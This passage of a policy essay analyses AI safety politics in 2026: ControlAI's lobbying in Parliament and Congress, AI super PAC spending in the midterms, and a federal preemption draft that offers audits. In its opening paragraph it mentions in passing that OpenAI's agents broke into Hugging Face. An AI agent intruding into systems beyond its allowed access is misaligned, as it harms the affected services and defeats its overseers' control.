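Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Four months earlier, 93 members of the two Houses had supported the milder statement. The signatories may not have been the same people, but the number fell less than one would expect if the original signatures had meant nothing. However, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime, which may have persuaded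 some lawmakers to sign. Like the statement, the letter also required only a signature, not a vote against the party leadership.

The letter asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that he would put human control of AI at the centre of that presidency in 2027. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He proposed four international guardrails, including independent checks on developers, but they did not amount to the ban that Sobel wanted.

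ControlAI can claim some of the credit, but the evidence for other influences is stronger. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes Burnham's concern to his conversations with the leaders of AI companies and the government's AI Security Institute, which Alfour had criticised for leaving extinction out of a report on AI trends. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but before Burnham took over. Burnham's speech gives some support to Leicht's advice to build up such institutes before fighting for laws, though ControlAI's briefings may have made Parliament more willing to listen.

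The clearest success for ControlAI would be a government bill with binding rules for the most powerful systems, because that is what its signatories asked for. Before then, MPs defying their party's instructions in a vote on an amendment would be stronger evidence of its influence than another letter. ControlAI could also test whether its briefings work by choosing at random which MPs to brief first. If those MPs then mentioned superintelligence in Parliament more often than the ones still waiting, the critics would have a much weaker case.

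### From Westminster to Congress

ControlAI's *How to Help* presents the British campaign as a proof of concept for other countries. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several hearings followed. In the United States, with little more than one full-time employee, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices over a similar period, according to lgonza. CAIP had also found it fairly easy to get meetings, but they did not lead to a law.

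About half of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster are peers, who never face voters or raise campaign money. Congress has no equivalent group. Most leading AI companies are American, so a British MP can support a ban without threatening many employers at home. A British prime minister with a majority can also turn a promise into law quickly, so persuading one person may be enough. An American ban would normally need 60 senators, a majority of the House and the president's signature. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted Burnham's speech with President Trump's position that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president.

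Even so, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced blunt bills in Congress. The bills would ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a federal safety process was ready. The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bills were still in committee after Democrats won both chambers in November 2026.

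ControlAI's part in the American proposal has given opponents something to attack. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) portrayed the proposal as a socialist import from Britain and stressed that Jaan Tallinn, one of ControlAI's backers, had led an early investment in Anthropic. The article repeated a claim that ControlAI had drafted Sanders's bill in London, but the TIME report it quoted credited ControlAI only with writing the British bill and consulting on the American one. British MPs do not face the charge that a foreign group wrote their bill.

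ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, has tried to avoid a partisan fight. He says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that his group shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. Republicans have joined Democrats in sponsoring a narrower AI Kill Switch Act, but Sanders is an independent on the left and Casar is a Democrat.

In 2025 Soares knew members of Congress who would praise his book only in private. By November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was publicly demanding a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Her statement is good evidence that an American politician can now talk openly about superintelligence. But she belongs to the party that was already more willing to regulate AI, and a ban would need Republican votes in the Senate.

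## Election spending in the 2026 midterms

ControlAI tries to persuade whoever is already in office, but American donors can also try to influence who gets elected. Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, two networks of super PACs with opposite views on AI regulation spent heavily to do this.

Spending money to elect an ally uses up influence and builds it at the same time. The money is gone whatever the result, but if the candidate wins, the donor has a friendly vote for two years in the House or six in the Senate. A donor may also gain when a politician who crossed it loses, because other politicians may then avoid crossing it, even if it never spends anything on their races. That fear is a kind of reputation, and like the president's reputation in Neustadt's account, it grows or shrinks with each public fight.

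Few advocacy groups can afford to spend this much. CAIP, a ten-person group, had a yearly budget of $1.6 million, little more than a tenth of what one network spent on a single House primary in New York. As a charity, CAIP also could not legally have spent anything on that race.

### Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon

Carrick Flynn, whose 2017 post had advised people to take influential positions before asking for laws, ran for Congress in 2022. He entered the Democratic primary for Oregon's new sixth district, where he and his supporters spent about $14 million. More than $11 million of that came from Protect Our Future, a political committee funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried. A researcher at OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, said that amount was several times the previous record for one group in a House primary, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don’t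 always win elections*.

Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state representative, by 38 percent to 19, as *Candidate supported by Bankman-Fried-linked PAC loses Oregon primary* (2022) reported the next day. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put the spending at $1,217 per vote for Flynn and $101 for Salinas. Flynn still finished second of nine, a good result for a newcomer, so the advertising probably won him some votes.

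Willamette Week blamed Carrick Flynn's defeat on the candidate as well as the money. Most voters saw Flynn only in television advertisements. He never tried to meet the mayor of the district's largest city, and he offended environmentalists by attacking efforts to protect the northern spotted owl. A rival's campaign manager thought the spending had turned the election into "a referendum on Carrick", which a little-known candidate was unlikely to win. Flynn had plenty of money but few local contacts, which take much longer to acquire.

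The spending also angered some Democrats. Daily Kos' *A major Democratic group sold out to a crypto billionaire* reported that Bankman-Fried gave $6 million to House Majority PAC, a leading Democratic super PAC, on 4 April 2022. Days later that group began spending $1 million to support Flynn, although it had never intervened in a primary like this. The political arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which supported Salinas, was furious. Another super PAC, Justice Unites Us, existed to support Asian Americans in politics, but its only independent spending at that point was $846,000 for Flynn, who is white. Willamette Week (2022) found that Protect Our Future had supplied the money, which official filings did not reveal until after the primary.

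Bankman-Fried's business collapsed that November, and the movement lost the donor after already losing the election and annoying part of the Democratic Party, so r was probably negative. One bad campaign doesn't prove that election spending fails, but it shows that conspicuous money can become the main thing voters and party officials know about a candidate.

### Leading the Future and Public First

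Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had opposed SB 1047. They gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million. Its main super PAC passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A nonprofit, Build American AI, runs policy advertisements.

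The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a very large sum, used some of it to punish candidates who wanted strict regulation, and supported friendly politicians in both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's spokesman. But Weigel (2025) pointed out in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that few Americans own cryptocurrency or care much about it, while anger about AI was already spreading in both parties. A politician could therefore win votes by opposing the AI industry.

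Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Public First wants the most advanced AI companies to disclose more about their safety work, supports limits on chip exports, and opposes preemption. Its central organisation, a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in early 2026. It works with three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and one named Public First, which supports both.

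Neither network talked much about AI in its advertisements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), one for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, quoted President Trump's praise of her, and one for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, praised her for standing up to drug companies. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found that Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while the network also promoted Chris Gober of Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

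Advertisements about issues other than AI, such as drug prices, may help elect a member of Congress who is grateful to the donor, but they don't build public support for any AI policy. A member who wins with them has made voters no promise about AI, and so can more easily disappoint the donor later.

### What the win rates leave out

By Bloomberg's count, which NDTV Profit published, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won (59 percent). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won (85 percent), with two races still undecided.

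These rates are weak evidence of which network was more effective, because Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. If, without its money, 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95 percent chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance, 42 would be expected to win. The real chances are unknown, but its 41 wins could have happened even if the money changed no results.

Leading the Future had a poor record in closer races. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and she lost. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. The money may have had more effect in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000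 on advertisements for his opponent, but the margin was so large that his opponent might have won without them.

A network can have good reasons to support candidates who are going to win. Members remember who helped them, and access is especially useful to a group that mainly wants to stop laws, since a bill can be blocked in either chamber or by a veto. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who had nearly $600,000 of support, afterwards stressed "preserving American innovation". McAdams, one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. But a candidate who will win regardless doesn't owe the donor much. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

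The spending totals need as much care as the win rates. Public First's $63 million is its own figure. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal filings to put the two networks' combined spending on the primaries at $50.7 million. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, so Public First's share was about $23 million. By 26 October Public First had added only $1.1 million for the general election. The other $39 million or so of its $63 million may include late spending, gifts to committees run by other people, and policy advertisements that don't tell anyone how to vote. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million from all AI super PACs, well below the $117 million total of Bloomberg's two figures.

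### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was then polling in single digits. In the primary on 23 June 2026, Bores came second with about 35 percent, four points behind another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

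Published totals for the race differ by millions of dollars. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* recorded spending as of early June, while HR NEWS (2026) and Fortune (2026) gave totals for the whole campaign.

| Count | For Bores | Against Bores | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $5.5 million | $4.2 million | All AI super PACs, to early June |
| HR NEWS | $13.2 million | $8.2 million | The two networks |
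| NDTV Profit | $15 million | $8 million | The two networks |
| Fortune | $27 million in all | (not separated) | "Two AI companies" |

The lowest figure, $3.9 million, leaves out the last two weeks of spending. Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) gave it as its total for Bores on 9 June, in a filing with the Federal Election Commission. If its final total was $13.2 million, it spent about 70 percent of that in those two weeks.

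The $13.2 million figure also fits what the committee received. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy took in nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC between April and June. The $15 million figure may include spending by You Can Push Back, a separate super PAC started by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen. It spent nearly $2 million on Bores, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Double counting could also explain most of the difference. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists six identical purchases of $294,142 in three days, and some of these may be repeat reports of one purchase.

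Adding You Can Push Back and two smaller committees, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance, to the two networks brings the total to a little over $24 million. That still leaves almost $3 million of Fortune's figure unexplained. It is also imprecise to describe all of the money as spending by two AI companies, since much of it came from individuals and some from people outside both networks.

Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but that result is hard to attribute to its spending. Calvin argued that the attack "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes" of a seat, because it let him run as the industry's enemy. Calvin is not neutral, since he had worked for the kind of law Bores wrote, but Weigel had noticed the same effect seven months earlier. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. The retiring congressman, the governor and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg all endorsed him,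 and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. City & State's *2026 congressional midterm elections* (2026) found that he had raised a larger share of his donations in the district than any of his main rivals had.

The seat also went to someone who agreed with Bores about AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. Leading the Future therefore spent $8 million opposing one supporter of AI regulation, and another won. Public First spent more and lost a likely leader on the subject, though Lasher will probably vote on AI as Bores would have.

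Leading the Future could still have gained if Bores's defeat frightened other politicians, but the evidence that it did is mixed. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won a state Senate seat on the day Bores lost. However, congressional leaders have been encouraging members to take no position on AI, according to Leicht, and members who stay silent are unlikely to sponsor an audit bill.

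### Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel

Two candidates who wrote state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won in San Francisco. UA.News reported that Public First had transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, won the state's eighth district after making that work central to his campaign.

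Unlike a member who has only heard a briefing, Wiener and Rutinel have already written bills, bargained with the companies and dealt with a governor's objections. But new members seldom control a committee, and in Baumgartner and colleagues' study the allies who seemed to help were people such as committee chairs. House members also face re-election every two years, so a donor who counts on Wiener or Rutinel for a law in 2029 may have to pay for another campaign first.

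Public First also supported sitting members of the House. One of its super PACs spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. She beat a challenger from the left in her primary. Public First also supported Maloy, the Utah Republican, who had introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Incumbents can act sooner than newcomers, though Foushee might have won without the money.

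### Money that frightened opponents without reaching a campaign

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its $20 million gift to influence federal elections. Most people had assumed the money would pay for election advertisements. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that forbids government contractors to make political contributions. At that point, the super PACs working with Public First Action had disclosed just $3.48 million in spending.

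News outlets had been wrongly reporting that Anthropic was funding the super PACs, and neither the company nor Public First Action corrected them. Transformer called the network "a paper tiger" but thought the mistake had helped, because Public First looked like a match for Leading the Future, politicians could support stricter rules with less fear of losing their seats, and other donors had a reason to join. Public First had the benefit of a large reserve without spending it, but any politician relying on its protection might have received less than the headlines implied.

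The restricted money was still indirectly useful for elections. People usually take the legal limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work to be just under half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $20 million on public education, it could spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections and stay within that limit. By the summer it had found more of those donors, and Scripps News put its total funding at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

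Leading the Future also appeared to have more money than it did. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group claimed to have raised more than $140 million. Bloomberg counted at least $54 million in spending, and the group ended the campaign with just over $20 million, which together account for little more than half of the claimed total. Some of the rest may have gone to Build American AI or never arrived. Both networks had reason to exaggerate their funds, because a politician who believes the money exists may give way before anyone spends it.

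### Undisclosed donors and direct gifts

If Anthropic's money could not pay for election advertisements, other donors' money did. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors had passed through Public First Action to the super PACs. Adding the nearly $10 million from the following quarter brings the total to about $15 million. The anonymity is awkward for the network because its main policy demand is that AI companies be more transparent. Leading the Future's main super PAC, by contrast, named its donors.

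Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard", and both parties do use it. Transformer also accepted that secret donations and secretly developed AI systems are different kinds of danger. But the practice gives opponents an easy criticism, and Encode could have answered OpenAI's questions about hidden backers more easily if the wider movement had routinely named its backers.

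Leading the Future was also secretive about its money. Build American AI, part of its network, doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleged this broke disclosure rules.

Employees of AI companies can avoid the problem by giving directly to candidates, whose campaigns must name anyone who gives more than $200. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, and OpenAI employees more than $300,000. Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic's staff and Wiener more than $110,000. Transformer, whose main donor is Coefficient Giving, argued that these gifts were worth more than their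 size suggests because the candidate decides how to use them, while a super PAC has to work separately from the campaign and can easily get the message wrong.

One person may give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Almost 1,900 people would have to give the full $7,000 to match what Public First's network spent on Bores. Direct gifts also leave a public record of where the donors work. Opponents accused Bores of serving billionaires because of Public First's support, and a public list of donors who work at Anthropic probably would not have stopped that accusation.

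### Public opinion and the Democratic wave

Democrats won both chambers, and many had campaigned against technology companies. Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin who won after running on voters' unease about data centres. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan.

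In September 2025, before either network had run a candidate advertisement, Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Public First's money therefore did not create this opinion. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Industry spending had not made people like AI, although nobody can say how they would have felt without that spending.

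Opinion about AI was only one reason Republicans lost. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC with no special interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost its five biggest races. Graham's defeat was startling because Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Republicans were losing almost everywhere that night.

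Party seems to explain the results of the close races better than AI policy does. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost, though they should have done well if voters had mainly been choosing candidates for their views on AI. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat backed by Leading the Future, kept his seat.

Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres after Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that wants strict AI rules, spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for her. A Democratic wave can't explain his loss, so it is better evidence that money or views on AI can matter. However, it is only one race, and voters may have had other reasons to reject him.

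Voters gave AI more weight in exit polls than in surveys from before the election. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites one exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. HR NEWS had reported a few days earlier that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both findings can be true, because a voter can call AI a major factor and still rank food prices above it. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so it grouped people worried about electricity bills with those worried about extinction. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by blocking a data centre, without considering audit legislation.

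Money may have decided few races, and politicians may now worry more about voters than about Leading the Future. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expected members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, replied that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. His network is well placed to help block such regulation, because 41 senators can keep debate going and many of the members it supported come from safe seats.

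### Spending that provokes more spending

Both networks spent heavily on the New York race and ended roughly where they had started. Leicht thinks concentrated political money tends to have this result. If a few well-known organisations control most of the money for AI safety, opponents can easily identify them, raise money against them and make the donors the subject of the race, all for much less than the original campaign cost. Leicht calls this homeostasis, meaning that greater effort produces greater resistance and the system returns to its earlier state.

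He adds that competition between two networks makes this worse. A win by one is a public loss for the other, so each tends to enter the districts where the other is already spending. Baumgartner and colleagues found that opposing lobbies matched each other in much the same way.

Leading the Future is probably the best example of Leicht's point, although he was writing for safety donors. The network, which aimed to frighten politicians, attacked an obscure candidate, and Public First, Larsen and Guardrails Alliance all spent to defend him. Cohen said that Leading the Future had motivated his $500,000 gift. After the race, Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million following strong protests from OpenAI employees. In October, Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics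 was clearly not working.

Public First's supporters still had a reason to fight in New York. If Bores had lost badly with no one defending him, Leading the Future might have gained a reputation like Fairshake's for ending political careers, and then every later bill would have had fewer sponsors. On that view, $13 million bought some protection for politicians in other districts. Leicht mentions this defence but thinks the networks can do better next time.

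Leicht would divide the money among many separate groups with different politics. A Republican who wants strict security at AI companies could then get help from conservatives, and a left-wing Democrat could get help from people with no ties to the companies. Opponents would find it harder to campaign against all the groups at once. The groups would sometimes oppose each other, which Leicht thinks is healthy while nobody knows which safety policy is best. New donors will soon appear because Anthropic's planned share sale will make many of its employees rich, and Leicht wants the groups to exist before then.

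The case for keeping the money in one large network is that it can concentrate on the races that matter and build a reputation that small groups can't. Leicht replies that once a politician has a message that works and enough support to stick with it, more money adds little. The result in New York is some evidence for his view, because the side with more money lost.

The same race gives a reason to doubt Leicht's remedy. At least four committees besides Leading the Future's took part, with different founders and donors, but Fortune still described a contest between two companies. Leicht would say these committees were too similar, since they all supported the same Democrat for the same reason. Groups with really different politics might be harder to confuse, but they would need time to earn trust in Washington, and both sides are already preparing for the next campaign. Leading the Future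 intends to spend again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates Leading the Future supports.

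## Refusing a federal bargain in 2026

Leading the Future wanted Congress to override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered safety groups regular outside audits of the largest AI companies in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop AI models. Safety groups could support this limited law and try to improve it, or refuse it and expect better terms later. The most prominent groups refused, and one ran advertisements against Trahan.

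### The ten-year ban of 2025

Many of these groups had fought a federal override the year before. In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on state and local AI laws as part of its budget legislation. According to *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee paper opposing the ban, it would have replaced those laws with nothing.

The ban's opponents had little else in common. Civil rights and consumer groups wrote in NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) that AI was already affecting hiring, housing, health care and policing, and that states had begun to protect their residents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Washington group that had outlasted CAIP, ran a grassroots campaign. Common Sense Media reported the public response in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*.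 Populist conservatives also opposed the ban, and Leicht describes an alliance of people who in 2016 might have been at the Democratic convention or on the editorial board of Breitbart News.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An attempt to put a ban into the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he could not repeal them himself.

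The 2025 ban was easy for safety groups to refuse because it offered them nothing. The Senate vote is therefore a poor guide to how senators would treat a ban that came with federal rules, though it probably encouraged the coalition to think it could win again.

### What the draft offered

Obernolte and Trahan released their proposal on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text for people to comment on before anyone introduces a bill. Its 269 pages also dealt with schools, fraud and research. The main safety rules applied to companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in yearly revenue. Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have required each of these companies to:

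- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it,
- publish its risk assessments when it released a new model,
- report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger,
- hire a licensed outside auditor every six months, and give the auditor access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

Catastrophic risk meant a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control.

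Apart from the audits, these duties closely resembled those in California's SB 53. The auditor would have judged whether a company's safety plan was good enough and whether the company had followed it. But the draft counted precautions as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model might have passed despite being quite dangerous. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued, so a company that went 30 days without a required auditor could owe $30 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

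The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year to fund it for three years, although Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate bill. CAIP had estimated that its own bill would cost the government $60 million a year. Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed the auditors, set rules to keep them independent of the industry and revoked the licences of those who did poor work.

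In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal plan for advanced AI yet proposed. He thought its greatest advantage over state laws was the power to write detailed rules. Illinois had already passed a law requiring audits, but companies there will choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Federal licensing could counteract that. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety plan that Bullock considers barebones, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard.

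Bullock also found a serious gap in the draft, which let the government fine a company for failing to hire an auditor but did not clearly require companies to act if an auditor found their precautions inadequate. As written, it would have given the ten-person group its audits without much power to enforce their findings. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix this.

The audits could also have been in force for only two of the three years that the ban on state laws would have lasted. Companies would have had up to a year after the law passed to publish their plans and hire auditors, and the whole arrangement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

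### Which state laws would have fallen

The draft forbade states to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development included deciding what to train a model to do, training it, and judging whether it was safe to release. The draft still allowed states to enforce laws that apply to everyone, such as rules against fraud, and laws about what happens once a model is in use.

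Nobody could say exactly how many laws this covered. Some commentators thought it covered only the catastrophic-risk laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock doubted that courts would read it so narrowly, because they usually consider what a state law does as well as its wording. In National Meat Association v. Harris, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing.

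By the same reasoning, Bullock expected the draft to override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state laws on chatbots for children if companies could obey them only by changing how they trained their models. He was more worried about laws that states had not yet written. State legislatures had passed AI safety laws much more easily than Congress had, and the draft would have stopped them from responding as the risks grew between 2027 and 2029. He concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, but that a version with a narrower ban would be an excellent start.

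### How the safety groups answered

ARI began campaigning before the draft came out. In May it joined Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others in a petition asking Trahan not to sponsor a ban on state laws. MacKenzie reported in *Voters Warn Trahan* that the petition had more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters. On 1 June, three days before the draft's release, ARI launched advertisements telling people in Trahan's district to call her. Leicht writes that one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children, and that the advertisements did not mention the safety rules the draft would create.

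Brad Carson was ARI's president and had co-founded the Public First election network. In *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* (MacKenzie), he argued that Congress could pass AI safeguards without removing state protections for children, privacy and civil rights, and that the campaign would mobilise a broad coalition. When the draft appeared, he said in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (MacKenzie) that it turned the existing floor for AI rules into a "federal ceiling". He added that states had acted for twenty years while Congress stalled, and that he did not want to stop them.

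The draft published in June supports Carson's main argument, since it would have prevented California from strengthening SB 53 until the ban expired. Some of the wider warnings were exaggerated or at least premature. In a May letter to Trahan, Tech Oversight (2026) warned that a federal ban could threaten a Massachusetts law against deepfake revenge porn. The June draft would probably have spared that law, because the law punishes what people do with AI and doesn't tell companies how to build it.

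Opposition extended well beyond safety groups. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that she would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but could not accept any limit on states' power to protect workers. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Two days later, more than 130 organisations signed another letter against it. Its supporters included a service workers' union and the Center for Biological Diversity, according to Radio Free's *130 groups ask Congress to reject AI preemption bill* (2026).

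The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not be a basis for productive talks (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Two technology trade associations and four other House members, two from each party, supported it. But the White House disliked strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and Hooper Lundy noted that House Republicans feared the draft would hold back innovation. The sponsors could not have counted on either party, even if ARI had stayed silent.

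### Leicht's objection

Leicht liked the draft and thought the safety groups should have taken it more seriously. Writing in July, he inferred that they believed time was on their side, because state laws and public concern would keep improving the terms on offer. He also inferred that they had committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the 2025 ban.

He considered both decisions reasonable but thought they had drawbacks. An alliance of unions, child-safety groups and populists can agree to stop a federal ban, since each member has some state law to protect, but would find it much harder to agree on what to accept in exchange for one. A union gains little from audits for catastrophic risk, so it has no reason to give up state labour laws for them. If safety groups want to accept a limited ban in exchange for strong federal rules, their allies may refuse.

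Leicht also worried about politicians outside the alliance. He imagined a lawmaker who cares about extreme risks and would accept difficult compromises to get a law, but who disagrees with the safety groups on copyright, privacy or the economy. After watching what happened to Trahan, that lawmaker might expect "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it". Carson's election network could make the threat more serious, because it was spending millions of dollars on congressional races that summer.

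Leicht conceded that the draft would almost certainly have failed anyway. He was concerned with how it failed and what other lawmakers would conclude. He gave no example of a member who had backed away because of the advertisements, and he admitted that nobody knew how many potential sponsors they had frightened off.

### The case for a broad coalition

Supporters of broad alliances had set out their case before the draft appeared. A poll cited by Transformer found that extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing voters for the campaign group Humans First, argued that AI safety could never match the industry's money unless it joined forces with people who had power of their own. Those people will mobilise over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He thought companies and investors who answer to nobody were the cause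 of both these complaints and extinction risk.

John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to the general public, cares most about extinction but wants to bring people to the subject by "side roads". His example was a family in Ohio. The father is worried about his office job, a teenager is attached to ChatGPT, and a data centre is going up behind the school. The family already has reasons to want AI companies under control, and Sherman would start from those.

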